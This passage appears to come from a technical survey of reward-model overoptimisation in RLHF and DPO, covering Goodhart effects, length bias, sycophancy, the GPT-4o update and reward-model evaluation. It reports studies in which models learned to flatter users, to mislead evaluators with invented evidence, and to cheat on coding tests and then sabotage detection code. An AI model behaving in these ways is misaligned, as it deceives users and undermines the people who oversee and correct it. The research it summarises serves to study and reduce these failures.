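| No training | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
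| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation replaces fair answers with good ones, and acceptability rises. Once the fair answers have almost disappeared, optimisation can raise the proxy reward only by replacing good answers with bad ones, and acceptability falls. Most of this fall happens while the proxy reward rises by only 0.02, so a developer watching the reward would see nothing unusual.

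Best-of-n has the same problem, because an error too rare to matter in a single response becomes common in the highest-scoring of many responses. Best-of-4 draws the bad answer in only 8% of cases and has an average acceptability of 0.84. Best-of-64 draws it in 73% of cases, and its average acceptability falls to 0.54, well below that of a single sample.

The last kind, *adversarial* Goodhart, occurs when the policy tries to manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not think their models were capable of this, and they caution that their formulas may not hold for models that are.

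### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages the model from giving rare responses. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it discourages them enough depends on the *tail* of the reward's distribution, meaning how quickly scores become less likely as they get higher. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of a score above t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme scores are less rare.

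Suppose the reference model's response scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed. A policy could match the reference model 99% of the time and give a response scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by about 10 or more, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave a response scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would fall to 0.0003 nats. This pattern continues without limit as the high scores get rarer and more extreme, so some policies get an enormous proxy reward with almost no divergence. If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, these policies are no better than the reference model.

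This does not work with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t), both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats, so aiming for rarer responses would not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

They then scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best one they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward for a divergence of 13 nats. Catastrophic failure of this kind is possible in theory. These reward models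 did not show it, although no search can cover every string.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors and quality are not independent. Responses that the reward model greatly overrates may tend to be bad, as in Gans's example, which does not need a heavy tail. Optimisation can also fail when the errors average zero at every level of quality. If only responses of middling quality have large errors, in both directions, the highest scores will mostly go to middling responses that the model happens to overrate, and choosing more strictly will not find the excellent ones.

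### The same decline without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven penalty weights, and they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

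With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Policies with a light penalty often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

This effect of size can be reconciled with the finding that larger policies do not change the amount of overoptimisation. Under DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had also found less overoptimisation with larger reward models.

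Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the DPO win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well, and that is the form of the best-of-n formula. The experiments therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d grows, but they don't show which formula is right.

The cause is probably different from that in RLHF. DPO's loss doesn't constrain responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. A policy that gives A and B 50% each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that almost always gives C and gives A and B equally rarely. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to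 sequences that were not in the data.

The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. For models of the same size, neither the loss nor the share of preference pairs that the policy ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence in nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

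√min(ln M, K)

For a normal distribution, the best of n draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large. The divergence K of best-of-n is close to ln n, so the gain is about √(2K) standard deviations, and its dependence on K matches the earlier square-root relation. Unlike Anthropic's explanation, this one does not require the policy to stay close to its starting point.

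The part with M comes from a simple observation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. In the theoretical model, each response has an independent true reward, so the data carry no information about responses that nobody compared. No policy can then expect to do better than the best of those 2M responses, however far it moves. The exact limit is

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

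where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

If p is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of up to 9.9 nats and 100,000 support 12.2. Ten times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support only 7.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues advise choosing a divergence close to ln(pM), because a smaller one wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. A developer can't easily measure p for a real language model, so the advice is more useful for predicting how the right divergence grows with data than for calculating its value.

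The tests of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fitted better than linear or square-root growth with M. It also held with noise added to the labels.

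Using different model families partly addresses the worry that the gold and proxy models share blind spots, although a model still stood in for people. The rule also describes how much reward a given amount of data can support, whereas Gao's formulas describe how the reward falls under too much optimisation. Aouad and colleagues optimised with best-of-n and a method that reweights the reference model's responses. Neither updates a policy step by step, so the rule has yet to be tested for PPO, which uses divergence much less efficiently.

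## How training against a learned reward changes behaviour

A curve of true reward against divergence shows when answers get worse, but not how they change. Some changes occur under both training and best-of-n sampling, because both select for the reward model's biases. Training can also alter behaviour that the reward model never scored.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: people's choices between WebGPT answers, votes on technical answers at Stack Exchange, and dialogues in which a model had been prompted to write one good reply and one bad one. Average length grew from 100 tokens to 230 for WebGPT answers, from 203 to 257 for technical answers, and from 59 to 94 for dialogue replies.

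The researchers then grouped the answers by length, in ranges of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each group. Improvement within the groups made up 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT questions, 27% on dialogues and 53% on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers. The 2% is uncertain, because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%.

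They also replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the chosen target. For comparison, they sampled eight answers from the supervised model and kept the longest. The table shows how often simulated annotators built from OpenAI models preferred each method's answers to the supervised model's, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

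| | WebGPT questions | Technical questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the reward model, which suggests that the policy learned little else from the reward model that these annotators valued. The annotators may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain this result, because on WebGPT questions and dialogues the longest of eight answers were longer than those from the length reward and still did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length reward's win rate on dialogues fell from 64% to 51%.

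The bottom row also gives the maximum average length that selection could produce. If a reward model picked one of eight answers to each WebGPT question, its picks could average at most 141 tokens, while PPO reached 230. Training can therefore strengthen a bias well beyond what the original model usually writes. It doesn't always do so, since PPO's dialogue replies were shorter than the longest of eight.

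The length bias came mainly from the reward models. On the WebGPT data, the reward model agreed with 61.5% of the labels, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but agreement fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. These reward models were weak by later standards, so the exact shares are now of historical interest. GRPO's standard loss can also lengthen bad answers, whatever the reward, but that is a separate problem.

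### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by accepting a false claim or praising poor work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

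To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

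Researchers tested the reward model used for Claude 2 both for selecting answers and for training. In the selection test, known as best-of-n, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3. As the number of answers increased, the selected ones deferred less to users' mistaken beliefs and less often repeated users' errors, such as naming the wrong author of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated such errors more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, so they don't prove that training is worse than selection, but they do show that sycophancy can fall in one setting and rise in another with the same reward model.

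When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the dialogue that the reward model scored, best-of-n sampling returned less sycophantic answers than it did with the ordinary scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the conditions under which each method increases agreement. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with it and 0 for one that corrects it. The rate of agreement changes by

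training: Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

best-of-n: n × Cov(g, F^(n−1))

Cov is the covariance over the reference model's answers, and it is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of the other quantity. F is again the fraction of answers that score no higher than the given answer. The best-of-n formula assumes no ties in score. Agreement therefore increases under either method when agreeing answers are disproportionately common among high-scoring answers.

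Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score about 1 while corrections score about 0. At β = 1, the trained optimum agrees 40% of the time, and best-of-4 agrees 59% of the time. If the scores are reversed, these rates fall to 8% and 0.2%. If the reference model never agreed, neither method would make it start agreeing. With strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

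To measure how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each test prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. This may help explain the mixed results for Claude.

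More recent evidence suggests that preference training is often a minor source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on saved versions of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

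The developers of all three models used DPO or a related method rather than reinforcement learning against a learned preference reward. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training also wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy in the demonstrations may have come from earlier preference data. The study still shows that a developer who looks only at the last stage of training will miss a good deal.

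Preference datasets also differ in how much they favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated deserved agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In Anthropic's early dialogue data, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in a newer dataset that samples annotators from five countries. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the newer dataset, where annotators chose the less agreeable response slightly more often, so the choice of labellers and instructions matters a great deal.

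Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps against a language-model judge. Rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness led to 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed them. The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause problems; randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Across 14 models, placing a user's profile just before the question had a larger effect, 6.97 points, without any training.

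### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to roll out an update to GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Days later, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

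A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the changes to training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

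An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the developer adds user feedback with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training pushes the policy towards flattery. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes separate measurements of each change's effect, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

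OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial and the new reward signal both measured roughly whether users liked the answers, so the trial was poorly suited to finding a fault in the signal.

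The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had to replace the model because training had put the signal's effects into the weights. If the signal had been used only in a filter, changing the filter's score would have been enough. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

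### Answers that convince without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied a fault that evaluators may not notice at all, unlike flattery, which is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They also trained a coding model of the same size to solve programming problems.

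For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest unit tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

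| | Rise in overall approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. When defending a wrong answer on the passage questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

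Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO, caused the problem. The experiment used small models from 2023, and its evaluators worked under time pressure. They might have caught many of the errors with more time, but labellers who produce preference data also work quickly. A higher preference rate, such as InstructGPT's, is therefore good evidence that people like the answers but weaker evidence that answers to hard questions are correct.

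The experiment did not include best-of-n. Filtering with the same reward would also favour convincing errors, but only training could lead the model to commonly use a style of argument that it hardly ever used originally.

### Less varied answers

Even an accurate reward can make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO and best-of-16 on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, PPO's were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. A measure of logical contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference.

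Any method that concentrates on high-scoring answers is expected to lose some variety, and best-of-n also narrows the answers to a single prompt. But the researchers also compared summaries of 500 different posts, one per post. PPO's summaries were slightly more alike than the supervised model's, while those chosen by best-of-16 were at least as varied as the supervised model's by the measures of wording and meaning. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, so it alone can't explain the difference. PPO training had moved the policy towards a common style, whatever the post was about.

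A heavier KL penalty lowered both the quality and the variety of the summaries. Yue and colleagues saw a similar drop in pass@128 with a KL penalty in maths.

Training with PPO produced worse summaries than best-of-16 but was better at following instructions. The PPO model's lead over the supervised model was largest on instructions with several steps, which were unlike those in its training data. Kirk and colleagues suggest that handling unfamiliar requests well may be one reason chatbots trained with RLHF work well in practice.

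Earlier stages of training can reduce the variety of a model's answers more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through their training and measured how much the meaning of their answers varied on 15 tasks. A version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. A version trained for direct answers lost 38%, 23% and 5% in the same three stages. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

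The reasoning version had learned from only two teacher models, the other from more varied sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data largely determine where variety disappears. Their reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about a learned reward. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF still reduced variety in most of its tests with newer Llama models.

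Some of this loss is harmless, because some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% remained on instructions with checkable requirements. The fully trained models' stories varied 63% less in meaning, but a language-model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. The training helps a reader who wants one good story, but may hurt someone who asks for twenty different ideas.

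A loss of variety can also spread from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. As the models settled on answers to questions they had solved, they tried fewer different answers to questions they hadn't solved, where variety would have been most useful. Best-of-n can't cause this because it treats each prompt separately.

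### Calibration and skills outside the reward

A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct about 70% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested this on multiple-choice exam questions. The typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after post-training. Post-training included more than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a learned reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, also warns that RLHF can skew a model's probabilities towards the likelier answers.

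Suppose a calibrated model assigns 70% probability to answer A and 30% to answer B, and the reward model scores A higher because A is usually right. If the difference in reward is 1.35β, the formula for the optimum shows that training raises A's probability to 90%. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident. Best-of-n would also make A appear more often, but it leaves the model unchanged, so the developer could still read the original 70% from it.

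Training can also weaken skills that the reward does not measure, a cost that researchers call the *alignment tax*. Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension, sentence-completion and translation tests. Their remedy of mixing in pretraining text, called PPO-ptx, adds a term to the training objective:

J + γ × (average of ln policy(text) over samples of pretraining text)

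InstructGPT's training objective included a term that rewards the policy for predicting the kind of text it saw in pretraining. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8, and training used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement-learning responses. Adding the term reduced the drop in performance that reinforcement learning had caused on all the tests. It also took the model past GPT-3 on sentence completion, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and some reading comprehension.

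Raising the KL penalty worked less well. It greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored reading comprehension. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to the RLHF prompts, so it does little to directly restrain the policy on other text. It also measures distance from the fine-tuned model, so it can't undo damage already done by supervised fine-tuning.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of what they could do before. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas supervised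 fine-tuning on demonstrations can move the model towards text it would rarely have written.

These experiments rewarded success at the task, not a learned preference, so a reward model that keeps pushing the policy further from its starting point could still cause considerable forgetting. Best-of-n causes none because it leaves the weights unchanged. For a developer who has decided to change the weights, the finding is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning over training on other people's answers.

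### Misconduct learned from faulty tests

Anthropic researchers found a more serious side effect in 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending a program early so that it appeared to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew allowed this kind of cheating.

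At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and reasoned about hiding its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made its chat answers look normal, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

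The study shows that training on a faulty reward can change a model's behaviour on tasks very different from those being scored. It does not show that learned preference rewards have the same effect, because its rewards came from coding tests and the researchers had taught the model how to cheat. If the researchers had used the same tests only to choose among a fixed model's programs, they would have accepted some cheating programs, but the model's behaviour on other tasks would not have changed.

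## Better reward models and limits on optimisation

Overoptimisation requires both a flaw in the reward and enough optimisation to exploit it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of evaluators' approval, the trained models became more accurate, so the problem there was the reward. In Gans's example, the reward model overrates a rare bad answer. With the same reward, a moderate KL penalty improved the answers and a weaker one made them much worse. A developer can therefore correct the reward or limit how strongly the policy is optimised against it. A KL penalty, like early stopping, limits optimisation without correcting the reward, and it holds back real improvements as well as errors.

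The best reward model also depends on its use. For best-of-n sampling, it must rank the best response first. For training, it must also give the policy's usual responses scores that differ enough for the policy to learn from them.

### What training needs besides accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone is not enough for policy-gradient training. A policy-gradient update weights each sampled response by how far its reward is above or below the average. If the policy's likely responses all get almost the same reward, the update barely changes the policy.

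They measure this separation by the *reward variance*, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. In the earlier example, where the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.45. Suppose another reward model scores A, B and C 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the rest of its range applies only to gibberish that the policy never writes. It ranks the three responses just as accurately, but the variance is 10,000 times smaller, and the gradient for C falls from 0.15 to 0.0015.

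Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The bound holds because low variance shrinks the higher derivatives of the objective along with the gradient, so a gradient that starts near zero can't grow quickly.

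A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair correctly but barely separates the likely responses, so the true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response much higher than the rest, and the policy soon learns to produce that response. The theorem assumes a policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, which no real language model has, and covers only how fast the policy improves early in training. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because an inaccurate reward model is easier to exploit later.

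For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 lead to the same choices as 0, 1 and 2.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, using a strong public reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own responses and some between other models' responses. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with all scores put on the same scale.

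| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the artificial one is partly why accuracy looks harmful. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself,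 which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the proxies' advantage faded, and the true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell.

Further experiments used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters and policies with up to about 3 billion. The best reward model depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

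### What a benchmark can predict

Public benchmarks give each reward model a single score, regardless of which policy it will train. RewardBench was the first such benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. One group of prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has many correct answers and tests whether the reward model scores those answers about equally.

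In a test of the benchmark, 113 reward models each selected the response they scored highest out of 16 from an 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included maths, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, so the benchmark is a good guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-n sampling.

The benchmark was a much weaker guide for training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with 17 of the reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO model. Only policies trained with the low-scoring reward models did noticeably worse.

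Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark also failed when used to train a policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of fine-tuned models than the policy, even though both descended from the same Llama base model. They also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. A reward model may fail to separate an unfamiliar policy's responses, or it may rank them wrongly, and developers can't tell which from the benchmark score. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

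### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates headings or long answers can retrain it or add a penalty, but usually learns how the change affects the policy only after an expensive training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer can estimate much of this effect before the run.

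Let f be a measurable feature of a response, such as its number of headings, and let Δr be the new reward model's score minus the old one's. A small policy-gradient step changes the average of f in proportion to the covariance between f and the reward. Editing the reward therefore changes the average of f by about

κ × Cov(f, Δr)

where the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. Early in training, κ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. Suppose half of a policy's responses contain a list, and the edit raises their scores by 0.4 relative to the others. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.10. If only a tenth of the responses contained a list, it would be 0.036, so the same edit would change the policy's behaviour more slowly.

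The researchers tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. They made eight edited reward models that valued headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less, and a ninth that kept the old values. Starting from six versions of the policy, they did 54 training runs of 200 steps each, and they fixed every forecast before the runs began. They excluded two edits under a rule set in advance, because many of the responses had reached the length limit. For the other six edits, the forecasts agreed across all six starting policies on the direction of 20 changes, and all 20 were correct. The forecasts explained 82% of the change in headings, list markers and length.

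A simpler forecast measured how much a response's score fell when the researchers deleted the feature. It explained only 50% of the change, and only 7% for length, while the covariance forecast explained 84%. Responses with more headings also tended to be longer, so an edit that favoured headings rewarded length too, which deleting the headings doesn't reveal. When the researchers replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the covariance forecast explained 66% of the change without refitting.

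Quality was harder to predict. The researchers used two stronger reward models as the gold standard and ranked the six edits by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking correlated with the observed one at 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so a developer who chose an edit based on a short trial would have chosen badly. The forecast assumes that the policy stays close to where it started, and the policy had moved furthest after edits that made headings less valuable. The three better reward models did keep their predicted order, but three is a small sample, and all the evidence comes from one small policy.

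Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling about 16 responses per prompt, scoring them with both reward models, and repeating the calculation partway through training. This takes far less compute than a training run, but it can reveal problems only with features that the developer has thought to measure.

### Fresh comparisons and repeated training

A reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. This happened with the Pong agent whose comparisons all came from early play. In each round of repeated RLHF, the developer collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, trains a new reward model on them, and optimises the policy again.

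Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed this process for four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and PPO trained a 410-million-parameter policy against a much smaller proxy. After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy moved more than about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the gold score after four rounds stayed positive even at such distances.

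Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did far better than the first round's, even though it used no more data, so the fresh comparisons must have helped because they matched the policy's current outputs. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

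Restarting the policy each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous policy instead, early damage persisted, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A corrected reward model doesn't by itself repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the newly trained policy gave steady improvement but did not catch up with a full restart.

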